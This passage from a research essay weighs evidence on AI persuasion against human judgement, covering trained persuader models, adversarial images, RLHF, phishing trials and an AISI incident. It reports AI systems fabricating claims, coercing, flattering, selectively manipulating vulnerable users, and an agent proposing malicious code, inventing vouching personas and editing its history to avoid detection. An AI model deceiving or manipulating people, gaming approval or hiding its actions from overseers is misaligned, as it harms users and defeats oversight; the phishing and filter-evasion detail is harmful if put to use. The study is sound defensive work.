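Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutors some of the invented claims and asked whether they were true. The longer a prosecutor had trained, the more often it judged them true, even though the claims invented later in training were easier to spot. Training the prosecutors to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they still used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before.

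Penalising those tactics directly worked better and cut their use by more than half. The juror's belief shift then rose by only about a quarter during training, compared with at least three quarters without the penalty. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts.

These results may not hold for people. The prosecutor could practise repeatedly on the same juror, which kept no memory of earlier games. The juror was also a language model that had learned to follow instructions. One trained prosecutor wrote, "I urge you to update your belief", which a person would probably find strange but a model might obey. The prosecutors and juror were all Qwen models from Alibaba, so they may have shared blind spots. The model that played the juror also counted the fabrications.

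Other experiments suggest that models can give way easily. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), three rounds of misleading persuasion cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 56% to 27%, so it abandoned about half of its correct answers. In the quiz from *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude's arguments for wrong answers reduced people's correct answers by only about 22%. This comparison is rough because the questions and persuaders were different. A model may also say it agrees without changing its belief. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) notes that models sometimes report a different belief when someone asks them in a neutral setting, although people do this too.

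But models are not always easier to persuade than people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say publicly when a reply has changed their mind. They asked eight models to take the role of the original poster and decide whether each reply would change the poster's view. Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the models were right 54% to 59% of the time. Some models accepted too many arguments, while others, such as GLM-4.7, rejected most of the arguments that had worked.

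People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material or sounded confident, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post and showed no clear preference for confident wording. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, so using several of them would not fix this mismatch. A persuader who trains against models in place of people may therefore become very good at persuading models and only slightly better at persuading people.

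Better stand-ins may be possible. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, who created the Old Bailey game, gave models mathematical rules that describe how people depart from ideal reasoning. One rule changes how much weight a person gives to her earlier beliefs and to new evidence:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

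A perfect reasoner has α and β equal to 1. Suppose a juror thinks guilt is 30% likely and then hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A perfect reasoner would raise that estimate to 63%, but a juror with a β of only 0.5 would underuse the evidence and raise it only to 46%.

Small models that trained against a variety of these simulated jurors shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models that had trained only against perfect reasoners. The advantage held even against GPT-5-mini, which was not following any of the rules. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader learned from the target model's internal probabilities after each turn, and what it learned also worked on models it had not trained against. No persuader can read a person's beliefs in that way. Because all the targets in both studies were models,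 the studies show that persuasive methods can transfer between simulated targets, but not whether they transfer to people, which is what matters for Dai's worry.

### Average shifts and rare failures

The results from people fit the idea of a ceiling fairly well. Larger models brought small gains, personal information brought even smaller ones, and most of the effect faded within months. If the average person's opinions were easy to control, tests with 77,000 participants and several kinds of optimisation should have shown some sign of it. Even the best combination in 2025 moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

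Many people can change sides even when the average shift in opinion is modest. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who opposed a position before talking to AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Many of those who switched may have had good reasons for doing so.

A small rise in the average effect can also mean a large rise in extreme reactions. Suppose persuasive effects follow a bell curve across people, with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 20. About 1.3 people in 1,000 would then move by more than 70 points. If a better persuader raised the average by 40%, to 14 points, and the spread stayed the same, that figure would nearly double, to about 2.6 in 1,000.

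Very rare failures would not show up in the average. If one message in 10,000 completely reversed its reader's opinion and the others did nothing, the average effect would be 0.01 points. The uncertainty in these experiments is usually at least 20 times as large. The persuaders also had little chance of finding such a message. In the 2025 experiments, they drafted at most 20 replies per turn, or about 140 in a typical conversation, and the reward model selected replies for their predicted effect on ordinary participants.

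No published study appears to have trained a persuader on live people through many rounds of reinforcement learning, as Wei and colleagues did with a model. Advertising companies may have searched harder for persuasive messages, but mostly to get clicks and purchases, and they have little reason to publish their failures. The evidence from people therefore covers only light and moderate pressure, while the evidence for heavy pressure comes from models, which may be much easier to exploit than people. An experimenter could test people under heavier pressure by using questions with known answers, increasing the number of drafts searched from ten to thousands, and counting how often careful people accept a wrong answer.

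## Whether harder search finds errors that careful people miss

Nobody appears to have run that experiment with arguments, but researchers have run a similar one with pictures. A program can adjust a picture hundreds or thousands of times until a neural network mislabels it, and researchers can then show it to people. Recognising a cat takes no reasoning, so this is very different from persuasion. But pictures allow a much more extensive search than conversations do, and the right answer is usually clear.

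### Doctored pictures seen for a moment

The search requires measuring how each small change to a picture affects the answer, which no one can do in a person. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore searched against ten neural networks at once, as a stand-in for human vision. They also blurred the outer parts of each picture, as the eye does. The program could change each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is noticeable but too small a change to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

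Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black-and-white patterns. The 38 participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, they also saw pictures with the alteration turned upside down, which adds as much clutter but hardly affects the networks. They made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Similar alterations had a 57% to 89% success rate in fooling networks not used in the search.

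In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the program had altered the image towards "dog". They chose the program's target label more often than chance. The effect was clear in the fastest third of answers, but too small to detect in the slowest third.

Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with unlimited time would not be fooled. They relied mostly on their own inspection of the pictures, plus an email survey of 13 people about a picture of a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. They suggested that extra time may let the brain correct its first impression, or that unhurried people may have weaknesses of their own that these networks cannot reveal, because the networks process a picture in a single pass. The first explanation would support Shah's hope for slow judgement, and the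 second would support Dai.

### Looking for longer

Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to decide whether pictures with the same large alterations showed a cat or a dog. People got 13.5% of them wrong, compared with 8.9% of the control pictures, which had the alteration upside down, so more time did not remove the effect. But the researchers thought the alterations might have covered details that people needed, and the high error rate on the control pictures suggests that some of the online participants were not looking very carefully.

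They then tried much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 steps. People saw two versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and said which looked more like, say, a cat. There was often no sensible answer, because the picture might show something unrelated, such as an omelette. People still tended to choose the version that the program had pushed towards "cat". In one experiment with alterations of only 2 steps, they chose the expected version 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had played no part in the search chose it 85.3% of the time.

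The experiments show that a change that looks like meaningless noise can influence unhurried people in a direction someone chose in advance. But a slight preference between two omelettes is not a failure of judgement, and when people had to label a single picture, they made few mistakes even with alterations of 16 steps.

Asking people to choose from a short list of answers can also make their judgements look more like a machine's than they are. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often guess how a machine would label a doctored picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance.

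### A more human-like stand-in

The effect became far larger in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), which used "robustified" networks for the search instead. During training, a program keeps altering the pictures to fool the network, which has to learn the right labels anyway. The network stops relying on many patterns that mean nothing to people, so an alteration that still fools it is more likely to fool a person too.

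The researchers limited the total change to each picture to a distance of 30, on a scale where two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a change of that size would move each colour value by about 8% of its range. Random changes of this size do not affect what people see. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

When the search used a robustified network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal, whereas changes found using an ordinary network had almost no effect. The researchers could also choose the wrong answer in advance, and people then gave that answer about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the chosen animal, within the same limit, did not make people give that answer. Gaziv and colleagues call the altered pictures "wormholes" because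 a small change to the picture makes people see something completely different.

Like the classifiers Shah studied, people make mistakes on pictures fairly close to ordinary ones, at least when they only glance at them. The limit on how much a picture could be changed was the same for both kinds of network, so the difference in results came from using a better stand-in for people. This supports the suggestion that people seem robust partly because attackers have had poor models of them.

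It is less clear that people were making a mistake. The researchers tried several kinds of starting picture, with these results.

| Starting picture | How often people chose the intended animal |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the main image collection | 60% |
| Photographs of the same kinds of animal from elsewhere | 51% |
| Miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

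The bottom row started as noise, so the program was in effect drawing an animal. Someone who sees a recognisable dog there is not wrong to say "dog". The program may have done much the same with the photographs, by drawing a faint dog over a frog. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, interprets the result in roughly this way, arguing that robustified networks classify animals almost as people do, so changing a network's answer requires changing what the picture looks like to people.

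By the definition used here, a viewer who says "dog" has made an error only if she would retract her answer after learning how the picture was made. To show that unhurried people can be fooled, researchers need a better standard of truth than what people see, a problem that Elsayed and colleagues anticipated.

The effect changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on an extremely short glimpse. But even 800 milliseconds is too short for anyone to reason about a picture. The wormholes are the best candidate so far for a new kind of error, because a search found them and no familiar bias would have predicted them. However, they are errors of quick perception, and Shah already expected quick judgements to be unreliable.

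One reader of the essay worried, as Christiano had, that an AI system trained on people's judgements about values would inherit similar weaknesses. The animal experiments make this somewhat more plausible but don't test it.

### When the search finds the stand-in's mistakes

Even robustified networks don't always classify pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) searched for pictures that pairs of these networks would label differently. One network might confidently label a picture a lion while the other labelled it a container ship. Each search could try up to 11,000 pictures and used an image generator so that the results would look like objects rather than noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

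On these pictures, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average across the four networks was bound to be 50%, because people had to side with one network or the other each time. But none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest, even though people largely agreed among themselves. The majority answer among the other viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

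Another 17 robustified networks, which were not used in the search, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Networks that did better on standard tests of resistance to attack agreed with people no more often.

A hard search can therefore exploit the stand-in, much as Gao and colleagues' system exploited its reward model. The people in this experiment had as much time as they wanted and were mostly consistent on pictures about which the two networks disagreed. But the search was designed to make the networks disagree, not to mislead people, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people would resist a search aimed at them.

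Reznik and colleagues also mention that each person may have weaknesses of their own, which would stay hidden because nobody can search against one person's visual system. If so, asking a friend would be a good defence, since the friend would probably see the picture correctly. Asking a friend would do little against weaknesses that everyone shares.

### Steering people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a four-step method to test whether a program trained on a model of people could then steer real people.

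1. People played a simple game with no adversary, while the researchers recorded every choice and reward.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict a player's next choice from everything that had happened so far. This network was the stand-in.
3. A second program, the adversary, played many games against the stand-in. It controlled the rewards, and reinforcement learning taught it which ones led the stand-in to do what the researchers wanted.
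4. The adversary then played against new people. It could not read their minds, so the stand-in followed each game and updated its estimate of the player after every real choice. The adversary used that estimate to plan its next move.

In one game, people chose between two options 100 times. An adversary chose when each option paid out, but had to make each pay out on 25 turns, so neither was better overall. People still chose the adversary's preferred option about 70% of the time, when equal payouts would normally lead to about 50%. The adversary tended to put the other option's payouts on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, and players never saw the payouts they had missed.

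In a second game, people had to press a button when they saw one symbol and not press it when they saw another. They made almost a quarter more mistakes when the adversary chose the order of the symbols than when the order was random. In a third game, people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary, which then decided how much to return. One version of the adversary learned to keep as much as it could and another learned to share the money evenly, and both largely succeeded.

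Dai's argument holds only if a search on a stand-in also works on real people, and here it did. But the errors were familiar. People often give up on an option after a few bad results and so never find out that it has improved. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple rule that programs use to learn from rewards, so this kind of weakness is not unique to people. Careful thought would not have helped the players much, because they could not see the missed payouts and had no reason to suspect that anyone was arranging them.

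These games are also much simpler than a conversation. *Attractor Inversion* (2026) describes behaviour in the first two games using a network with only four internal units. It finds that the adversary's pattern of rewards changes which way players' choices drift when no reward arrives, rather than winning players over one turn at a time. Looking at single rewards might therefore reveal nothing, and the paper proposes a method for detecting the steering. If four units are enough to describe a player, it is not surprising that practice on a model carried over to people. A model of how someone weighs an argument about a medicine would probably have to be far more complicated.

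### Approval for wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, makes the model's mistakes harder to find. The language models answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs, and evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer or program was correct.

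Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. Evaluators accepted wrong answers from the trained models more often than from the same models before training, by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. Some trained models picked out or invented evidence for a wrong answer. Others wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

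In 2025, a review on LessWrong reported serious bugs in the study's code, which had made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward misleading answers. When the reviewers fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they no longer found the effect. This weakens what at first looks like the best evidence that harder search defeats considered judgement. The reviewers did not dispute that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had worked on another study that found it can.

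The bugs matter a lot to a developer who wants to know what ordinary training does, but less to the question of what people can detect, because the evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The evaluators' errors seem familiar, since people have long trusted tidy evidence and tested programs with easy cases. Training made the models more likely to produce wrong answers that evaluators could have caught only with checks they tended to skip.

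Carroll's earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and colleagues, 2024), trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from users simulated by other language models. The trained models learned to manipulate and deceive users who would reward them for it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

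Someone who checked such a system by reading 50 randomly chosen conversations could easily miss the problem, because there is about a 36% chance that none of them would involve a vulnerable user. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what a system can learn from exploitable feedback, but not how many real people would reward manipulation.

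A few months later, in April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. It released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead.

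The testers' unease was the kind of gut feeling that Dai counts among people's safeguards. It was justified, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The public also noticed the flattery quickly, partly because so many people were using the same model and could compare their conversations. Flattery is one of the oldest kinds of manipulation. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, so we can't say how many more mistakes people made because of the update.

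### Explanations written to win trust

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a newer experiment, looked at explanations for wrong answers. It gave 205 people 40 test questions each, with an AI system's answer and a short explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in different combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Other models rated how trustworthy the explanations seemed, and the researchers removed the lowest-rated ones. This was a light search that used language models' ratings in place of readers' ratings.

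Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. In about 65% of cases, they named the explanation. The average rating in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be chance, so people who relied on the explanation could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment does not show how much the search contributed, because it mainly compared wrong answers with right ones. Measuring the search's effect would require comparing wrong answers that had heavily optimised explanations with wrong answers that had ordinary ones. The differences between writing styles are closer to that comparison. The most trusted combinations usually had a neutral tone and included citations, statistics or equations. For the best one, trust was 0.91 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But with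 126 possible combinations, each would have had only about 50 ratings for wrong answers, so some of the highest scores were probably due to luck.

People have long trusted claims that sound like expert advice, so this too is a known kind of error. Flattering and emotional explanations generally did worse than neutral ones, so a persuader who tested many styles would probably settle on one that looks like careful, honest advice. That style is harder to recognise as manipulation than a hard sell.

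### Haste, low stakes and unfamiliar questions

In nearly all these experiments, the participants were rushed, had little to lose or knew little about the subject, so their mistakes may be due more to those conditions than to the persuader. A surgeon checking advice about her own patient might do much better.

Haste explains some of the results but not all of them. The wormholes were about as effective at 800 milliseconds as at 100, and small alterations still influenced people who could look for as long as they liked. There is less evidence for text. Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked to a deadline, and Fan and colleagues' participants took 45 minutes on average to answer 40 questions and complete a questionnaire. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviewed earlier research on people working with AI systems and concluded that people with more time can check the AI's suggestions and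 are more accurate, while those facing tight deadlines tend to follow the suggestions. No study described here gave people hours to examine what a heavy search had produced.

Higher stakes may not make people more careful in the way the objection assumes. The 2025 review cites research in which people inspect an AI system's output more closely when mistakes have serious consequences, but also research in which they become more willing to use the system. They may be looking for help because they are afraid of getting the answer wrong, and a persuader could exploit that.

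Unfamiliarity seems to matter most. In the 2026 experiment, participants trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers much more than wrong ones.

| Basis for trust | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

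Participants who said they relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers more than other participants did, but trusted wrong answers almost as much. Some may have already believed the wrong answer, so what they thought they knew would have confirmed it. The groups may also differ in other ways, because participants chose which basis to name. But if the pattern is real, even people who know something about a subject may be better at recognising a right answer than at rejecting a well-presented wrong one.

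Little other research helps settle this question. For a 2025 review, Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, most of them about fooling machines, and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use those machines.

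## Whether defences hold in high-stakes decisions when the persuader adapts

Employers have studied phishing in much more detail, because it costs them money. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that imitates a trusted sender, usually to get the target to click a link, type in a password or approve a payment. Many employers send their own staff harmless imitations and count the clicks. The targets are busy with their normal work and don't know when a test is coming. A click is also fairly clearly a failure of judgement, since few people would click if they knew who had really sent the message.

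Clicking a phishing link is usually a small failure, however. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click alone often does no harm, because other security measures check links and block automatic downloads.

### Training and the strength of the lure

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of these tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Each employee received one fake email a month. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link saw a page explaining how to avoid phishing. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an ordinary error message.

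Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. The lure, the story used in an email to get a click, affected the rate far more. The middle column of figures shows the average for the four trained groups.

| Subject of the email | Clicked without training | Clicked with training | Share of clicks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% | none |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% | 67% |
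| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% | 25% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% | 29% |
| OneDrive file | 9.9% | 9.1% | 8% |
| Docusign request | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% | 26% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% | 10% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 1% |

Training never lowered the click rate by more than about three percentage points, however tempting the lure was, so it prevented only about a tenth of the clicks on two of the three strongest lures and almost none on the vacation email. The Outlook email does not fit this pattern, but only about 16 people in the untrained group clicked on it, so chance could easily explain that result.

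This is close to the comparison needed to test the third reading of the claim, because each lure went to people with and without the safeguard. The result is roughly what Dai would expect. But nobody had worked harder on the vacation email than on the others. It probably did well because employees care about their holidays and often get real messages about them, and advice on spotting odd emails is little use when the email looks routine.

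Choosing the best of ten lures is still a simple form of search (best-of-n with n equal to ten). An attacker who picked a lure at random would get clicks from about 13% of employees. If he first tried each one on a few hundred people and kept the best, he would get 31%. That gain of 18 points is about ten times the 1.7 points that training takes away. He may also need only one click. If he sends the vacation email to ten people, the chance that at least one of them clicks is about 97%, and training barely changes that by lowering each person's chance by 1.7 points.

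Persuaders can also succeed by trying repeatedly. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the last one.

The 1.7 points may understate what good training could do, because most people in the trained groups received very little training. Only those who clicked saw the page, more than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds, and people finished the training on 24% of visits. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. Careful people may be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since employees who finished a page of plain advice showed no improvement of this kind.

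Other large trials were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the employees saw a training page after clicking. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training worked just as well if it came later, when employees were under less time pressure, and that rewards did not help. It also warned that training could make employees overconfident. Ho and colleagues report that training in the same trial worked no better than an email threatening consequences for the next failure, so employees may have benefited mostly from the reminder that phishing exists.

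### Lures written for one person

Thousands of hospital employees received the same few emails, but an attacker can also write a separate email for each target that mentions her projects or her colleagues. This used to take so long that it was worth doing only for valuable targets, but language models have made it cheap. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested such emails on 7,700 people, using their email addresses to look up information about them. According to Phishing Tackle, a security company, the personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, emailing all 7,700 people would cost about $230.

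In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, using information about the target added less than a point to political persuasion. Personal details probably serve a different purpose in an email, which is to give the reader a reason to think a stranger's message concerns her. Someone who has agreed to discuss politics doesn't need that reason because she is already paying attention.

A smaller experiment suggests an attacker may not need many details. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people, mostly from universities.

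| Email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

The AI system searched the web for each person and wrote an email based on what it found. The human experts sent a single email to everyone in their group, offering students and researchers a place on a research project, and got just as many clicks. But with only about 25 people in each group, the true rates for the experts and the AI could differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had more reason to click than most people.

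More importantly, AI matched the experts without their labour. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites a similar result from a study of 9,000 people at a university, where AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university did as well as emails written by communications professionals.

Personal details can also make people less suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails, and the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious they tended to find it (a correlation of −0.49). The participants had been asked to judge the emails, and people going through their own inboxes may pay less attention.

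### Warnings in advance and labels

In psychology, "inoculation" means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it, usually by showing them a weakened example and explaining how it works. Phishing training works in almost the same way, since an employee clicks on a harmless fake and then learns what she missed. The hospital trial is therefore a reasonable field test of inoculation, and the benefit was small.

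The benefit of training may not last long either. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people scored better on security quizzes straight after training, but their scores had returned to their original level four or five months later. In another study, the benefit of one session had disappeared after a month. The hospital also required an annual security course, and employees who had taken it in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue for it.

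The hospital trial did not test the training against an attacker who adapts to it. Trained and untrained employees received the same emails, and nobody rewrote them to avoid the signs that the training pages described. A real attacker could take the course and do this. A specific warning is easier to learn but also easier to get round. A general warning to distrust messages covers more tricks but makes people ignore more genuine messages. The hospital counted only clicks on fake emails, so it would have missed this effect.

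Software can give warnings too. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written some of the phishing emails, to judge 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. It caught 97% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the genuine ones. With only 18 genuine emails, that lack of false alarms would not be surprising even if the model wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten.

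An attacker can also test his drafts on the same software and send only the ones it misses. Claude missed about ten phishing emails, and if drafting costs almost nothing, he can send those and discard the other 350 or so. Heiding and colleagues similarly adjusted the old spam they wanted to use for comparison. Email programs kept blocking it, so they toned it down until every program they tested let it through. An email that gets past the software may be less persuasive, which would limit the attacker's gain.

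A label saying that a message comes from AI does not tell the reader whether the message is true. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, a label that made everyone ignore Claude would have prevented a 15-point loss when Claude argued for wrong answers, but it would also have prevented a 12-point gain when Claude argued for right ones. If Claude had argued for the right answer on at least 60% of the questions, people would have scored lower with the label than without it.

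Labels also work only if the sender attaches them or someone else detects that a machine wrote the message. An honest company will comply with a labelling rule, but an attacker already committing fraud has no reason to. If people come to expect labels, they may trust an unlabelled message more than they should.

### When one error is enough

An employer can live with a few bad clicks if other defences contain the damage. Someone who can release a large payment, or install software on thousands of computers, may have to be right every time. Suppose that a persuader deceives her in 1% of attempts. This is better than the hospital's employees did against even the weakest lure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that she fails at least once in 200 is

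1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

The obvious remedy is to require a second person's approval. If the two people's mistakes are unrelated, the persuader deceives both in one attempt in 10,000, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls to 2%. But a message that fools one careful person is more likely than most to fool another. The table shows what happens if the second person approves 30% of the deceptions that get past the first.

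| Approvers | Chance per attempt of deceiving them all | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 87% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two, with the second fooled in 30% of the cases where the first is | 0.3% | 45% |
| Three, with each fooled in 30% of the cases where all the earlier ones are | 0.09% | 16% |

A second approver still helps in the third row, but much less than a manager would expect from the second row. The overall risk stays below 5% only if the second approver accepts at most one in 39 of the deceptions that fool the first. The 30% is invented, and an organisation would have trouble measuring its own figure because it would first have to collect many messages that had fooled one approver.

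The fourth row probably understates the risk. A message that has already fooled two people may be very persuasive, so the third approver could easily accept more than 30% of the messages that reach her. If she accepts 80%, the risk is 38%, only slightly lower than with two approvers.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk when the persuader adapts, because he may learn from each refusal what the approver checks. If his chance of deceiving a single approver rises from 1% to 2% after the first hundred attempts, his overall chance of success over 200 attempts is 95% rather than 87%. With two approvers, he will look for messages that deceive both, so they will make the same mistake more often than they would against an ordinary fraudster.

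Extra approvers have drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. If each wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, two approvers will block almost 10%. They also take twice as much time, and each may check less carefully because she expects the other to catch any problem.

### Two attempts on software maintainers

Open-source software is code that anyone may read and propose changes to. A maintainer, often working alone and unpaid, decides which changes to accept, and those decisions can affect a great many computers. Two attempts to get malicious code accepted show how much the pressure on a maintainer can vary.

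The first concerned XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many versions of the Linux operating system include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public records. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and many more useful contributions followed. In April 2022, people using other names began complaining that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow. Collin replied that he had health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. One of the complainers said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else.

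By the end of June 2022, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By December, Tan could change the code directly, and he published his first release in March 2023. In February 2024, he added a hidden backdoor that would have let him run commands on affected computers without logging in. The complainers were probably fake, since many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet.

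Collin's mistake was to trust Tan with control of the project. Checking Tan's early work more carefully would have helped little, because that work seems to have been good. Two years of useful work was strong evidence of Tan's ability but weak evidence of Tan's intentions, and Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance must cover both. Many of the messages Collin received also came from people who seemed to agree with one another, and the timeline mentions nobody who argued the other side.

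The second attempt happened by accident, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unauthorised actions in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

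In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

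A student, Sinan Can Demir, had raised the alarm, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters report. Two accounts, both run by the agent, argued in detail that he was wrong. Demir said they made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He did not know he was arguing with a machine. He then asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code, and its answer supported his suspicion, so he stood by his warning.

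The cases differ in too many ways to show that maintainers can resist AI but not people. The agent had a few days, while Tan had more than two years and could show a long record of useful work. The maintainer who refused had also heard a warning from an outsider. AISI advises caution because it saw only a few events under unusual test conditions and cannot be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

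Both attempts were also discovered, so the comparison leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, which are the ones where the defences failed completely.

The two cases show that persuaders can respond to a defence while it is operating. Tan's backdoor caused errors in other people's tests, so he published a false explanation and a fix that made the errors stop. The agent changed its story within days. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

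### Procedures that do not depend on spotting the lie

Some defences work even when the target believes the persuader. HR Dive reports that the researchers who ran the hospital trial recommended password managers that work only on the correct website. These programs store the address where a password belongs and will not fill it in on a copy of the site at another address. An employee who is convinced by the email is therefore still safe unless she types the password herself. The programs take some setting up and are an occasional nuisance when a genuine site changes its address.

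Checking through a separate channel applies the same idea to requests from people. If an email from the finance director asks for an urgent transfer, the approver calls the number in the company directory and ignores any number in the email. The persuader then has to control the phone line as well, however convincing the email is. If the call exposes 95% of the deceptions that would otherwise fool the approver, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds falls from 87% to about 10%. Each call takes a few minutes, and some real payments will be late because the director can't be reached.

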